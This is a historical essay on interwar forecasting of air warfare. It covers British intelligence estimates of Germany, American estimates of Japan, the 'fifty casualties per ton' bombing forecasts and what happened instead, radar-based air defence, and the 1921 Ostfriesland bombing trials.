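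In about 1937, British air intelligence identified 738 German bombers in units but judged only 500 to 600 serviceable, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. The staff studies of 1938 were nevertheless very gloomy. Planners knew Britain's weaknesses in detail. Only five of its 29 fighter squadrons had modern aircraft, and the guns on those aircraft did not yet work above 15,000 feet. Officials also used estimates of German bombing power to forecast civilian casualties. Germany's weaknesses were harder to see from London. In June 1938 its stored fuel covered about four months of full wartime needs, and its army had only a handful of divisions to spare for the French frontier.

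Murray suspects that the Chiefs of Staff made their reports more pessimistic than necessary in the hope of larger budgets. On 23 September 1938 they wrote a more optimistic paper, but by then Neville Chamberlain, the Prime Minister, had been negotiating with Hitler for more than a week. Oliver Stanley, a Cabinet member, asked what the balance would be if Britain gave way and had to fight a year later, but he asked so late that the Chiefs never finished an answer. His question was probably the most useful one anyone put to them, because Germany had three armoured divisions in 1938 and six a year later.

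Historians disagree about whether the estimates caused the policy. Chamberlain told his sister on 20 March 1938 that he had abandoned any idea of a guarantee to Czechoslovakia, before the staffs produced most of their studies. He seems to have used the studies mainly to win over doubtful colleagues. A more accurate estimate would have made that harder, but he might well have ignored it, as he ignored the warnings from inside the German general staff.

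### American estimates of Japan

American observers judged Japan's industry very well. In the 1920s they reported that its aircraft factories depended on imported raw materials and American machine tools, and were slow to switch models. In 1928 Major W. B. Duty pointed out that Japan had too little civil flying to build a reserve of pilots. Each of these weaknesses mattered in the war. The prototype of the Raiden, a Japanese naval fighter, flew almost three months before the American Hellcat's. But the first production Hellcat appeared in the same month that the Japanese navy accepted the Raiden for production, and six months later the navy had received only 14 Raidens. Pyke counts 23,505 Hellcats and Corsairs, the US Navy's two newer fighters, against 9,793 fighters of all comparable Japanese types.

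The Americans judged Japanese weapons and tactics much less accurately, especially after 1937, when Japan invaded China and kept foreign observers away from its forces. The Japanese navy's Type 93 torpedo burned pure oxygen and could run about 20,000 metres at 48 knots, while the standard American destroyer torpedo ran about 5,500 metres at 45 knots. The Japanese had also trained hard for night fighting, and off Savo Island in August 1942 their cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers in a night battle without losing a ship. The Americans expected the battleship *Yamato* to be a smaller ship with 16-inch guns, but it had 18-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons. This last mistake did them little harm, since *Yamato* did almost nothing in the war before American aircraft sank it.

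In 1941 Stephen Jurika, an American assistant naval attaché, sat in a Zero, the Japanese navy's main fighter, at an exhibition near Tokyo and copied down its weight. Officials in Washington told him to be more careful, because the figure seemed too low for such an aircraft. The Japanese had saved weight by leaving out armour and protected fuel tanks, which American designers would have included.

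Pyke argues that the industrial estimates mattered more than these errors, because the Americans planned a long war of attrition and were right that Japan could not win one. This is convincing for the war as a whole, but the same correct estimate misled them about Japan's intentions. In December 1940 the Secretaries of State, War and the Navy thought Japan was more likely to pursue its aims in South-east Asia without war, because its forces were already stretched. According to *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, American policy came to rest on the assumption that the mere presence of US forces would deter an attack. The article adds in the Americans' defence that Japan had no firm plan for starting the war until the autumn of 1941, so no attaché or codebreaker could have found one before then.

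### Prejudice and secrecy

Historians once explained Western misjudgments of Japan's strength mainly by racism. John Dower, the best known of them, wrote in 1986 that Western intelligence reports presented prejudice as fact. Since then John Ferris, Thomas Mahnken and others have read many more of the reports and put more weight on Japanese secrecy, fast technical change and mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. Pyke agrees with them and names secrecy as the main cause.

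The best evidence for this view is that American reports on Japanese aviation were accurate in the 1920s, when visitors could see the factories, and got worse once they could not, while American racial attitudes changed much less. Ferris also finds that many Western assessments of the Japanese army were strikingly accurate, which general contempt for the Japanese would not explain. Estimates of the Japanese navy fit this view less well. Pyke finds them mediocre throughout the period, though the navy may have guarded its ships more carefully than its aircraft.

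But secrecy explains only why the Americans lacked information, and prejudice helped shape what they assumed instead. A 1927 report said that the Japanese "is not a natural flyer". Pyke finds some truth in the passage because Japan was short of trained mechanics, but this seems generous, since a shortage of mechanics is not evidence about natural ability. The belief that Japan could only copy foreign aircraft fairly described its industry in the 1920s, but American intelligence officers still held it in 1941, years after it had stopped being true. It probably lasted so long partly because it fitted what many of them already thought about the Japanese.

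### Japan's Total War Research Institute

Some of the most accurate forecasts of the Pacific war came from Tokyo. The Japanese government set up the Total War Research Institute in 1940 to teach promising officials, officers and businessmen how to run a country at war. In the summer of 1941 about 35 students, most of them in their thirties, formed a mock cabinet and simulated a war with the United States using figures from their own ministries. They concluded in late August that Japan would win at first and then lose a long war, which the Soviet Union would eventually join. Hideki Tojo, the army minister, heard their report. By later accounts, he told them it was only a desk exercise and that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either.

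The study changed nothing, partly because Japan's leaders already knew most of what it found. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026) notes that the War Ministry and the army's intelligence staff had reached similar conclusions. Wada's *Japanese Perspective of Total War* shows that the leaders expected a long war before it began. The alternative was to accept American terms and withdraw from China, which the army refused to do. Because of the American oil embargo, every month of delay also left the navy with less fuel. On 6 September a conference in the emperor's presence put preparations for war ahead of diplomacy and set a deadline for the talks.

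The students could not make anyone respond to them. A minister who accepted their result would have had to tell the army to give up four years of conquests. Hata records in *Comparative Analysis of Japan and U.S. Global Strategy 1941-43* that on 15 November, three weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government and the high command instead approved a plan for ending the war. The plan relied on Germany to help defeat Britain and on the Americans to lose the will to continue. *The Shock of the First World War*, a study of what Japan learned from that war, describes the decision as a bet that early victories would somehow lead to a final one.

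### How staffs could have noticed their errors

American and Japanese analysts agreed that Japan would lose a long war. The American secretaries took this as a reason to doubt that Japan would attack, which was mirror imaging. They could have checked this reasoning against Japan's 1904 attack on Russia, a much larger power. They could also have compared their December 1940 memorandum with the Orange plan, which anticipated a surprise Japanese attack, and seen that the two disagreed.

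Worst-case counting means taking the least favourable figure for everything uncertain and then adding the figures up. Each choice looks prudent, but the total describes a very unlikely situation. The British could have noticed this in 1938 by making the same deductions on both sides for untrained crews, missing reserves and fuel shortages. They could also have tried to work out how war looked from Berlin, where a senior naval officer wrote that summer that Germany would lose a war against Britain and France.

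After 1937, American officers saw no sign of original Japanese aircraft or tactics and concluded that there were none. They could have tested this conclusion by asking whether an attaché would have seen a new weapon if it existed. He probably would have in 1925, because the Japanese let him walk through the factory, but he would not have in 1938, so the lack of reports by then meant very little. It would also have helped to note the year each statement was last confirmed by observation, since much of what the Americans believed about Japanese pilots in 1941 came from reports of the 1920s.

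## Forecasting air attack and preparing for it

To prepare for a knock-out blow, British officials estimated casualties by multiplying the weight of bombs they expected by the number of people each ton would kill or injure. They used these estimates to plan for hospitals, evacuation and coffins. In *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), the official history of Britain's wartime social services, Richard Titmuss drew on government files to compare the forecasts with what happened.

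### Fifty casualties per ton

Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War and caused 4,820 casualties, including 1,413 deaths, according to *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of Titmuss's history. That is an average of 16 casualties per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff wanted a figure for crowded cities, so it used only the aeroplane raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The sixteen night raids had caused 52 casualties per ton and the two day raids 121. Most of the day-raid casualties occurred on 13 June 1917, when bombs killed 162 people and injured 432, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). The Air Staff took the night-raid figure, rounded it to 50 and assumed that one casualty in three would die.

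The night figure was based on 1,088 casualties and an estimated 21 tons of bombs. Titmuss points out how weak this evidence was in his second chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. Another official history put the weight of the bombs at about 24.5 tons. Two of the sixteen raids caused more than 40 per cent of the casualties, and 123 people were killed or injured at a single printing works. The total also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 crushed in a rush for a shelter. Without those two groups, and with the heavier tonnage, the ratio falls to 38 casualties per ton.

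Titmuss also objects that the ratio could not stay constant. Three tons of bombs fell on London in the worst raid of 1918. If hundreds of tons fell every day, many Londoners would soon have left, died or gone to hospitals outside the city, and each further ton would hit fewer people. But officials kept multiplying the expected tonnage by 50 as it rose. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from.

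| Year of forecast | Expected weight of attack | Casualties a day at 50 per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day | 32,200 |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for a fortnight | 35,000 |

The Air Staff reached the 1937 figure by estimating that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry a total of 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for attacks on France, then made further deductions for bad weather, British defences and wear. It also warned that the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours.

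That year the Committee of Imperial Defence had to consider compensation for civilians. It assumed that sixty days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At 50 casualties per ton, that total requires 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, which is close to the Air Staff's forecast. The most frightening British estimate of the period was therefore simply the daily tonnage multiplied by the number of days and the casualties per ton.

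### Beds, breakdowns and gas

Other departments used the same multiplication to make their own estimates. *Preparations*, Titmuss's chapter on the emergency medical service, traces the forecasts for hospitals. In 1926 the Ministry of Health thought London would need 36,000 beds for air-raid casualties. By 1939 officials estimated that the country would need between 1 million and 2.8 million beds, depending on how long each patient stayed. Even if stays were short, they expected to need 430,000 beds by the fourth week. The Home Office calculated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass burial in lime instead.

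The Ministry of Health's hospital staff did not believe these figures. They asked whether a country could go on fighting with such losses. But they felt unqualified to argue with the Air Ministry and did not share their doubts with other departments. When they consulted the Minister for the Coordination of Defence, he repeated the Air Ministry's latest estimate. In April 1939 a Cabinet committee settled on 300,000 beds because it thought the country could manage no more.

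In October 1938 eighteen psychiatrists told the Ministry that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Applied to the government's estimates of killed and wounded, that ratio implied 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other disorders in the first six months. Titmuss found that such fears were based on little except instinct. The best evidence was that up to 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in underground stations on one night in February 1918, which officials took as a sign of panic, although it was also a sensible response to an air raid.

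Officials had no comparable number for gas. In 1938 the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department assumed that, by weight, a quarter of the bombs would contain gas, a quarter would be incendiary and half would be high explosive. The department thought the use of gas "problematical", and told services that did not deal with gas to plan as if high explosive would replace it. It had nevertheless devoted five of its first eight handbooks to gas, partly because scientists had studied gas for years while the government had refused to pay for research on ordinary bombs.

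Better evidence on the effects of high explosive came from Spain. The department first used reports of raids on Barcelona in March 1938, in which 42 tons of bombs had apparently caused 3,000 casualties, to raise its multiplier from 50 to 72 casualties per ton. About six months after adopting the higher figure, the Home Office received data for almost the whole war. These showed that 730 tons of bombs had fallen on Barcelona and caused 17.2 casualties per ton, almost exactly the rate British cities would later experience. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether anyone passed these data on to the other departments.

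### The sum worked again with wartime figures

About 71,000 metric tons of bombs, flying bombs and rockets fell on the United Kingdom during the war, according to *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, an appendix to the history. Applying the pre-war method to that weight gives 3.55 million casualties and nearly 1.2 million deaths. *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, the next appendix, gives 60,595 civilian deaths, about a twentieth of the calculated deaths.

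The table shows each forecasting error separately. The rate for large cities comes from *Arithmetic of Stress*, the chapter in which Titmuss compares the forecasts with what happened. The daily weight of bombs for 1940 is based on the assumption that nearly all of that year's 34,870 tons fell after June.

| Input | Forecast | Wartime record | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons a day on Britain | 600 | About 190, July–December 1940 | 3 times |
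| Casualties per ton, large cities | 50 | 15 to 20 | About 3 times |
| Casualties per ton, whole country | 50 | 4.2 | 12 times |
| Share of casualties who died | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5 | 1.6 times |
| Deaths per ton, whole country | 17 | 0.85 | 20 times |

Titmuss mainly blames the assumed casualty rate, and for the country as a whole he is right. Planners had applied a casualty figure from London to every bomb, but many bombs fell in suburbs and fields. In early 1941 a ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties in the most crowded parts of the London region and fewer than three where the population was thinnest.

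For London alone, the tonnage forecast was the larger error. The Air Ministry thought the city might receive nearly 10,000 tons of bombs in a fortnight. Aircraft dropped about 9,300 tons on it in the whole war, including about 8,200 in 1940 and 1941. That was roughly 33 tons a day over the eight months of heavy bombing. The British estimated these weights largely from the number of German sorties, and German claims for seven big raids were 2.7 times the British estimates. Even if the Germans were right, London received only about an eighth of the forecast daily weight.

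The multiplier of 50 may also have been more reasonable than it looks. The wartime rate of 15 to 20 comes from cities that many children had left and where many people slept in shelters. If these precautions halved the casualties, the rate without them would have been 30 to 40, close to the corrected figure for 1917–18. Nobody can check this properly, because no British city was heavily bombed without such precautions.

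The hospitals had far more room than they needed. They held at most 7,380 air-raid casualties on any day in September 1940, according to *Hospitals in Demand*. The psychiatrists' forecast was even less accurate, and no one has found anything like the three million breakdowns they predicted. In *Argument of Strain*, Titmuss reports that fewer people came to clinics with neurotic illness during the raids, suicides fell and drunkenness dropped by more than half. Some of these declines may have occurred because clinics and police were too busy to record every case, and *The Psychologist* notes that historians still disagree about how bombing affected morale.

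Officials greatly underestimated the problem of homelessness. They had thought so much about deaths that they planned little beyond short-term shelter and food for people who lost their homes. In London and other large cities, bombs drove about 35 people from their homes for each person they killed, and by June 1941 some 2.25 million people had been homeless for a time.

### What Britain did because of the forecasts

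Some of the resulting preparations were useless. In 1931 a committee proposed a police cordon around London to stop people fleeing in panic. Later the police asked for 17,000 soldiers to help keep order at stations and shelters. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. There was no mass panic, and air raids killed far fewer than a million people in Britain.

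The evacuation did more good, though officials timed it for bombing they expected as soon as war broke out. About 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, left the cities under the government's scheme in September 1939, but most had gone home before the heavy bombing began a year later. Half a million fewer people left Greater London during the nine months of bombing than in the weeks around the outbreak of war. The scheme still worked in 1940 for families that wanted it, and moving even a short distance helped. Casualty rates in boroughs on the edge of inner London, such as Hampstead, were about a third of those at the centre.

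Shelters were probably the most valuable protection, and the government was slow to see what people wanted from them. It had planned for short daytime raids and feared that people would refuse to leave deep shelters. Haldane (1938), a biologist who had sat on the Cabinet's air-defence committee in the 1920s, wrote in *ARP* that raids he had witnessed in Spain had largely changed his views. He campaigned for deep tunnels, but the government refused, and in September 1940 Londoners occupied the underground stations. Most people never sheltered there. In November 1940 about 13 per cent of Londoners slept in public shelters of all kinds, 27 per cent in household shelters and 60 per cent in their homes. After studying raids on south London that December, the Ministry of Home Security estimated that fuller use of nearby shelters would have halved deaths and serious injuries among people exposed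 to the most common size of heavy bomb.

The hospital programme had mixed results. Officials searching for 300,000 beds discovered how bad many hospitals were, and built the first national system for moving patients, doctors and equipment between them. The army's sick and wounded filled some of the spare beds. But hospitals had made room in September 1939 by sending patients home "to recover untreated", as The Spectator (1950) complained in a review of Titmuss. During the bombing, at least 70,000 casualty beds stood empty while ordinary sick people waited for treatment. The government paid hospitals for reserved beds, so many voluntary hospitals had a financial reason to keep them empty.

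The forecasts also affected diplomacy. On 24 September 1938, just back from meeting Hitler, Neville Chamberlain told the Cabinet that he had flown up the Thames and imagined a German bomber following the same course. Like the estimates of the Luftwaffe, the casualty figures came too late to cause his policy, but they made it harder for colleagues to argue for risking war. Winston Churchill, who opposed the Munich agreement, later wrote that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London". He had added to their fear with a speech in 1934 predicting that 3 or 4 million people would flee the city.

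An exaggerated forecast can discourage preparation as well as encourage it. In Hansard (1952), an MP recalled people saying before the war that it was futile for civilians to practise with buckets and stirrup pumps, because a major raid would leave everyone powerless. Volunteers used this equipment to put out many small fires in 1940 and 1941.

### Whether gas masks deterred gas

The British government had stored 19.5 million gas mask filters by the end of 1937. British Online Archives' *Civil Defence is Common Sense* says 40 million masks were distributed before the war, enough for most of the population. *Keep Calm and Carry One*, an essay on the mask and its carrying case, describes issuing them for free as a new obligation for the British state. Germany never dropped gas on Britain, so the masks were never used for protection against it.

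Gas masks may still have helped to prevent an attack. A surprise gas raid could have killed thousands of people without masks, but it would have achieved much less against people who had them, although masks would not have stopped mustard gas from burning the skin. Titmuss thought the Germans knew how far ahead Britain was in such precautions. If so, they could have taken the masks into account, but this does not show that they did.

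Fear of retaliation seems a better explanation than the masks. Britain made gas too, and in 1940 its commanders planned to spray it on German troops if they landed. From 1942 Germany was producing tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have, but German experts suspected that the Allies had it too. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. In both cases the victims had little protection and could not retaliate with gas, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The Soviet case is somewhat more useful, because many civilians there had no masks but the army could have retaliated, and Germany did not use gas in its bombing there either. The masks were probably a secondary deterrent at most. They were also an inexpensive precaution, and a government that did not provide them would have been relying on German caution.

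### Bombers without a test

The men who most feared the knock-out blow also planned to deliver one. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force from 1919 to 1930, claimed without any measurements that bombing's effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one. The RAF built its strategy around bombers but gave much less thought to whether crews could find their targets. Crews trained mostly by day and in good weather, and Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, who took over Bomber Command in 1937, warned repeatedly that they could not navigate well enough for war.

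Bomber Command began the war by attacking German warships in daylight. On 18 December 1939, 22 Wellington bombers reached the German coast near Wilhelmshaven and 12 did not return. The RAF soon moved most of its bombing to the night, when fighters could rarely find the bombers but crews could also rarely find their targets. For more than a year, however, the main evidence of the bombing's results was the crews' own reports of success.

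In the summer of 1941 David Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet's offices, examined more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken as they released their bombs during 100 raids. He compared each with the place the crew believed it had attacked. Only one in three of the aircraft recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, where smoke and searchlights made navigation harder, the figure was one in ten. Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles. In 1939 the Air Ministry had assumed that a German squadron could place 40 tons of bombs in a square with quarter-mile sides from 20,000 feet. Nobody had checked either air force's accuracy, and the ministry had credited the Germans with more than its own crews could achieve.

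The RAF could have run a test like Butt's in peacetime by sending crews with cameras to find an unfamiliar British town on dark nights. Instead, it learned what such a test would have shown only after nearly two years of war. It then got better navigation aids, but it also turned openly to attacking whole cities because they were large enough to hit.

American instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama taught a more precise theory. They described a modern economy as an "industrial web" in which thousands of factories relied on a few power stations, railways and makers of special parts, so destroying the right few would bring the rest to a halt. A favourite example was a flood in Pittsburgh that stopped a single factory from making a propeller spring and so delayed aircraft deliveries across the country. The bombers would fly high, in daylight so that crews could see their targets,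 and in close formation so that their guns would hold off fighters.

The instructors took most of their examples from the United States because they had little information on other economies and had not been told to study a particular one. Murray notes that the Air Corps developed its ideas with no specific opponent in mind, and that its theories were largely unprovable before a war. This applies more to the claim that an economy would collapse under bombing than to the claim that bombers could defend themselves, which exercises could partly test. Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school, used exercises in Kentucky in 1933 to argue that fighters could intercept bombers if observers on the ground reported the bombers' position by telephone. His colleagues, whose newest bombers were faster than the fighters then in service, paid little attention. He retired in 1937.

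On 17 August 1943 the Americans sent 376 bombers to the German towns of Schweinfurt, which made ball bearings, and Regensburg, which made fighters. They lost 60. On 14 October they sent 291 to Schweinfurt again and lost another 60, more than a fifth of the force. At October's rate of loss, about one crew in 300 would have completed the 25 missions required before going home. The Americans stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany until early 1944, when fighters with enough range to escort them arrived in large numbers. Murray says that doctrine had become dogma, and that the airmen had to learn the same lessons several times, with many lives lost as a result.

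The industrial web theory was sounder than the tactics. Germany withstood the attacks on ball bearings by using stocks, finding other suppliers and moving machinery. But when escorted bombers turned to synthetic oil plants in May 1944, German production of aviation fuel fell by more than nine-tenths within five months. The instructors were right that the loss of some industries could cripple the rest, though they could not have known from American examples which German industry to choose, and they were wrong to expect bombers to reach it without escorts.

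### Air defence tested piece by piece

Few people in Britain had much confidence in its air defences in the early 1930s. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through", and the RAF's exercises in the summer of 1934 gave little reason to doubt him. A standing fighter patrol strong enough to meet every raid would have needed far more aircraft than Britain had, and fighters waiting on the ground got too little warning. A. P. Rowe, an Air Ministry official, looked through the files and warned that Britain was likely to lose any war in the next ten years unless scientists found some new method of air defence.

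The ministry set up a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, the rector of Imperial College, which first met in January 1935. The ministry had already asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or its crew. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but thought an aircraft might reflect enough of a radio signal to reveal its position. Hugh Dowding, then in charge of RAF research, wanted a demonstration before spending much money.

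On 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt and Wilkins parked a van with a receiver in a field near Daventry, where the BBC had a powerful short-wave transmitter. A Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam, and its reflected signal was visible on the receiver's screen at up to about eight miles. The equipment could not yet measure range or direction, but the trial showed that the reflections were strong enough to use. By the end of the year the government had approved the first five stations of a chain that later ran along the coast.

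Tizard saw that detection alone would not bring a fighter close enough to see a bomber. In the summer of 1936 he arranged experiments at Biggin Hill, a fighter station south of London. Radar was not ready, so the controllers received the bombers' positions by other means, with the delays and errors that scientists expected from radar. They had to direct fighters by radio to meet bombers that kept changing course. Tizard suggested that the controller imagine a line from the fighters to the bombers, note the angle between it and the bombers' course, and send the fighters off at the same angle from their end of the line. If both flew at the same speed, their paths would form two equal sides of a triangle and they would meet at its tip. The controllers soon did this by eye, and could correct the fighters' course whenever a new position came in.

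The radar scientists also learned from the experiments how accurate and how quick their reports had to be. In later exercises with real radar, neighbouring stations gave conflicting positions for the same aircraft, so the RAF added a filter room, where staff compared the reports and passed a single track to the controllers. Coastal radar faced out to sea, so over land the system relied on the Observer Corps, volunteers who watched the sky and telephoned what they saw. London had already used a similar network of observers, telephones and plotting tables in 1918.

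The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* gives much of the credit to Dowding, who took over the new Fighter Command in July 1936 and built the network that connected all this. It also credits Thomas Inskip, the Minister for the Coordination of Defence, who bought more fighters than the RAF had asked for. Inskip reasoned that if Britain survived the first weeks, it could win a long war through its command of the sea. Fighters were also cheaper than bombers. The inflated forecasts probably helped him, since a Cabinet that feared 600,000 deaths had good reason to pay for defence.

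The system still made mistakes when war began. On 6 September 1939 fighters from several airfields took off in response to a false alarm, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes and killed a pilot. The RAF then hurried to fit its aircraft with a device that identified them on radar. By the summer of 1940 Fighter Command could usually get fighters into the path of a daylight raid without keeping them constantly in the air. Dowding admitted that radar estimates of the number of aircraft in a raid could be wrong by three or four hundred per cent, but a controller could still direct fighters if he knew roughly where the raid was.

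The Luftwaffe also tested Britain's defences less severely than the British had feared. The Strategy Bridge follows the political scientist Barry Posen in arguing that the Luftwaffe had never seriously prepared for a strategic air campaign against Britain. The best German fighter could stay over London for only a few minutes. The defences that worked by day largely failed at night, because the method developed at Biggin Hill brought a fighter only within a few miles of a bomber and the pilot then had to find it by sight. After German bombers switched to night raids in September 1940, Fighter Command shot down very few of them until the spring of 1941, when it had enough aircraft with their own radar.

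Germany had radar as early as Britain, and some of it was better. Its Freya early-warning set used a much shorter wavelength than the British chain, so its aerial was small enough for crews to turn and move, while the British relied on fixed masts up to 360 feet high. In December 1939 German operators saw the Wellingtons off Wilhelmshaven when they were still about 70 miles away. But the navy and the air force ran separate sets and had no quick way to pass a sighting to the fighter squadrons, and most of the fighters attacked only after the bombers had turned for home. The fighters still shot down half the force, so the delay did Germany little harm that day and its commanders had little reason to worry about it.

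German airmen had not planned for such a network because they expected a short offensive war in support of the army, with anti-aircraft guns protecting the cities. The British had expected the opposite and spent four years practising with the whole chain, from the radar operator to the pilot. Germany began building a system for its night fighters in the summer of 1940, after British bombers had started attacking its cities. By 1943 its radar stations and control rooms also served the day fighters, and tracked the American formations all the way to Schweinfurt.

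## The 1921 bombing trials and what they could prove

Airmen between the wars had few chances to drop live bombs on a real target. The best-known trials took place in June and July 1921, when American aircraft bombed captured German warships off Virginia. On 21 July they sank the battleship *Ostfriesland*. Both the airmen and the Navy's leaders said the trials had proved them right.

### What each side wanted to show

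Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell had led American air units in France and was now the deputy head of the Army Air Service. He wanted an air force independent of the Army and the Navy, and he wanted it to take over coastal defence, which had a large share of a shrinking budget. In 1920 he told Congress that aircraft could sink any battleship, and asked for one to attack (Correll, 2008, *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships*).

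The Navy had just run its own trial on the old battleship *Indiana*. Aircraft dropped dummy bombs, and the Navy then set off explosives where they had hit. It reported that bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship or put it completely out of action. But the Navy had limited the explosions by assuming that 11 per cent of bombs would hit, and Correll says other evidence pointed to about 40 per cent. After newspapers obtained photographs of the damage, Congress pressed for a public trial and the Navy agreed to a joint one.

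The minutes of the planning conferences, in the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, show that the two services wanted different trials. The Navy wanted to learn what each type of bomb did to each type of ship. Mitchell wanted to attack as he would in war and continue until the ship sank. A Navy captain objected that a 2,000-pound bomb would sink a destroyer at once, and nobody would learn how many smaller bombs it could withstand. Ship designers needed the Navy's experiment, while Congress mainly wanted to know whether aircraft could sink the ships. Neither trial would have shown whether Congress should stop buying battleships, because that depended on how aircraft would do against a fleet that was moving and shooting back.

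### How the bombers sank *Ostfriesland*

The Navy's rules required aircraft to begin with small bombs and work up to large ones, and inspectors to board the cruiser and the battleship between attacks. Twelve 163-pound bombs sank the submarine *U-117* on 21 June. Army bombers sank the destroyer *G-102* on 13 July and finished off the cruiser *Frankfurt* five days later. None of the Navy's 250-pound bombs that hit *Frankfurt* exploded, a kind of fault that inspections between attacks could reveal.

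*Ostfriesland* was a much harder target, with armour, many watertight compartments and a hull that had survived a mine in 1916. The table's figures come from *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), by the Navy captain who directed the aircraft.

| Attack on *Ostfriesland* | Bombs dropped | Direct hits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July, 250-pound bombs | 33 | 8 |
| 20 July, 550-pound bombs | 8 | 4 |
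| 20 July, 600-pound bombs | 11 | 1 |
| 21 July, 1,000-pound bombs | 5 | 3 |
| 21 July, 2,000-pound bombs | 7 | 0 |

The direct hits did little harm to the ship's guns or armoured parts. The bombs that fell beside it were more dangerous. A bomb that bursts on an open deck loses much of its force to the air, but one that bursts under water close to a ship acts like a mine and can crush the hull. By the morning of 21 July the engine and boiler rooms had partly flooded and the stern had sunk by three feet. By noon it had sunk by five feet.

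Mitchell had told his crews to aim the 2,000-pound bombs at the water beside the ship. The first fell at 12:18, and three exploded close enough to do serious damage. *Ostfriesland* rolled over and sank at 12:40.

Accounts differ over who broke the rules that day. Correll, who sympathizes with Mitchell, says that Johnson tried at the last minute to limit the Army to three of its largest bombs, although the written agreement allowed it two direct hits. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3* (2019) says that the plan had always been for three Navy bombs and then three Army bombs, and that Mitchell's crews had already ignored signals to stop that morning. The May minutes give the Navy's side some support, since the conference agreed that the fleet's commander would decide when the aircraft had scored enough hits. Mitchell said at the conference that everything was satisfactory.

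### What the trials left out

The official observers listed the trials' main weaknesses. The German ships lay at anchor, with no crews to control the damage and no anti-aircraft fire or fighters to protect them. The bombers flew low in good summer weather, guided by a line of destroyers. The observers still thought the airplane had proved a powerful weapon, because every ship that aircraft attacked with live bombs had sunk.

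The lack of a crew probably mattered most to *Ostfriesland*. Water came in all night with nobody aboard to pump it out. According to Naval Gazing, men from a tug had also gone aboard to look for souvenirs and left most of the watertight doors open. Naval Gazing argues that a competent crew could easily have contained the first day's damage, and that the ship would probably have survived the second day too. The first claim is convincing, but the second is hard to judge. Because the ship was already flooding when the largest bombs fell, the trial could not show what those bombs would have done to an undamaged ship.

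The only moving target was the old battleship *Iowa*, which the Navy sent to sea under radio control on 29 June. Flying boats had to find it somewhere between 50 and 100 miles offshore. They found it and dropped 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet as it zigzagged at about six knots, scoring two hits. Johnson pointed out that the same bombs would have scored 15 hits on a ship the size of *Ostfriesland*, and that critics had ignored the near misses. Mitchell kept his bombers out of this exercise. It was closer to a real attack than anything else that summer, but it attracted much less attention than the sinkings because nothing exploded.

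### How the Navy's rules would have biased the result

Mitchell's supporters complained most about the distance. Correll says the Navy insisted on water at least 100 fathoms (600 feet) deep and turned down suitable places nearer the shore. The minutes give the depth as 50 fathoms. Mitchell proposed a site off Cape Hatteras, where the water was deeper and the coast closer, but his bombers would have needed a temporary base there. In a 1959 memoir, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, Johnson adds that 100 fathoms was too deep to anchor the targets. The Navy's reasons seem genuine, and it was fair to test an aircraft's range.

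The limit of two direct hits was a more serious problem. If two 2,000-pound bombs had struck the deck, the Navy could have stopped the trial with the ship's upper works wrecked and the hull still afloat. The inspectors might then have reported that a battleship could survive the largest bomb in service. But the fatal damage came from near misses, which did not count toward the limit. Long pauses for inspection also prevented the airmen from making the concentrated attack they would have made in war.

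The Navy also ruled out torpedoes because it wanted to study bombs, although Mitchell asked for torpedoes at both conferences. The trials therefore produced no evidence about the weapon that would sink most of the battleships lost to aircraft at sea.

### The rival readings

The Joint Board published its conclusions on 19 August, signed by General John Pershing, the Army's chief of staff. It accepted that bombs could overcome the defences built into the ships, but found that darkness, fog or bad weather would make it much harder for aircraft to find a fleet, according to JFK+50's *Bombing Tests Prove Projectiles Superior* (2021). It concluded that the battleship was "still the backbone of the fleet" and would remain so as long as sea trade was vital to success in war. Because that condition did not depend on what aircraft could do, no improvement in them could have shown that the conclusion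 needed revising.

Mitchell wrote his own report, which reached the newspapers in September. He claimed that if his crews had been free to attack as they wished, none of the ships would have stayed serviceable for ten minutes. He could not have known this about a ship with a crew and working guns. His superior, who had already asked once for Mitchell's dismissal, said that one of the two men must go, and the Secretary of War kept Mitchell.

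Johnson gave a more useful forecast than either of them. He wrote in October 1921 that land-based bombers could sink ships 100 to 200 miles out. Ships farther out would not be in serious danger until heavy bombers could take off from and land on carriers, which they could not do in 1921. Readers could check his forecast every year against the aircraft then in service.

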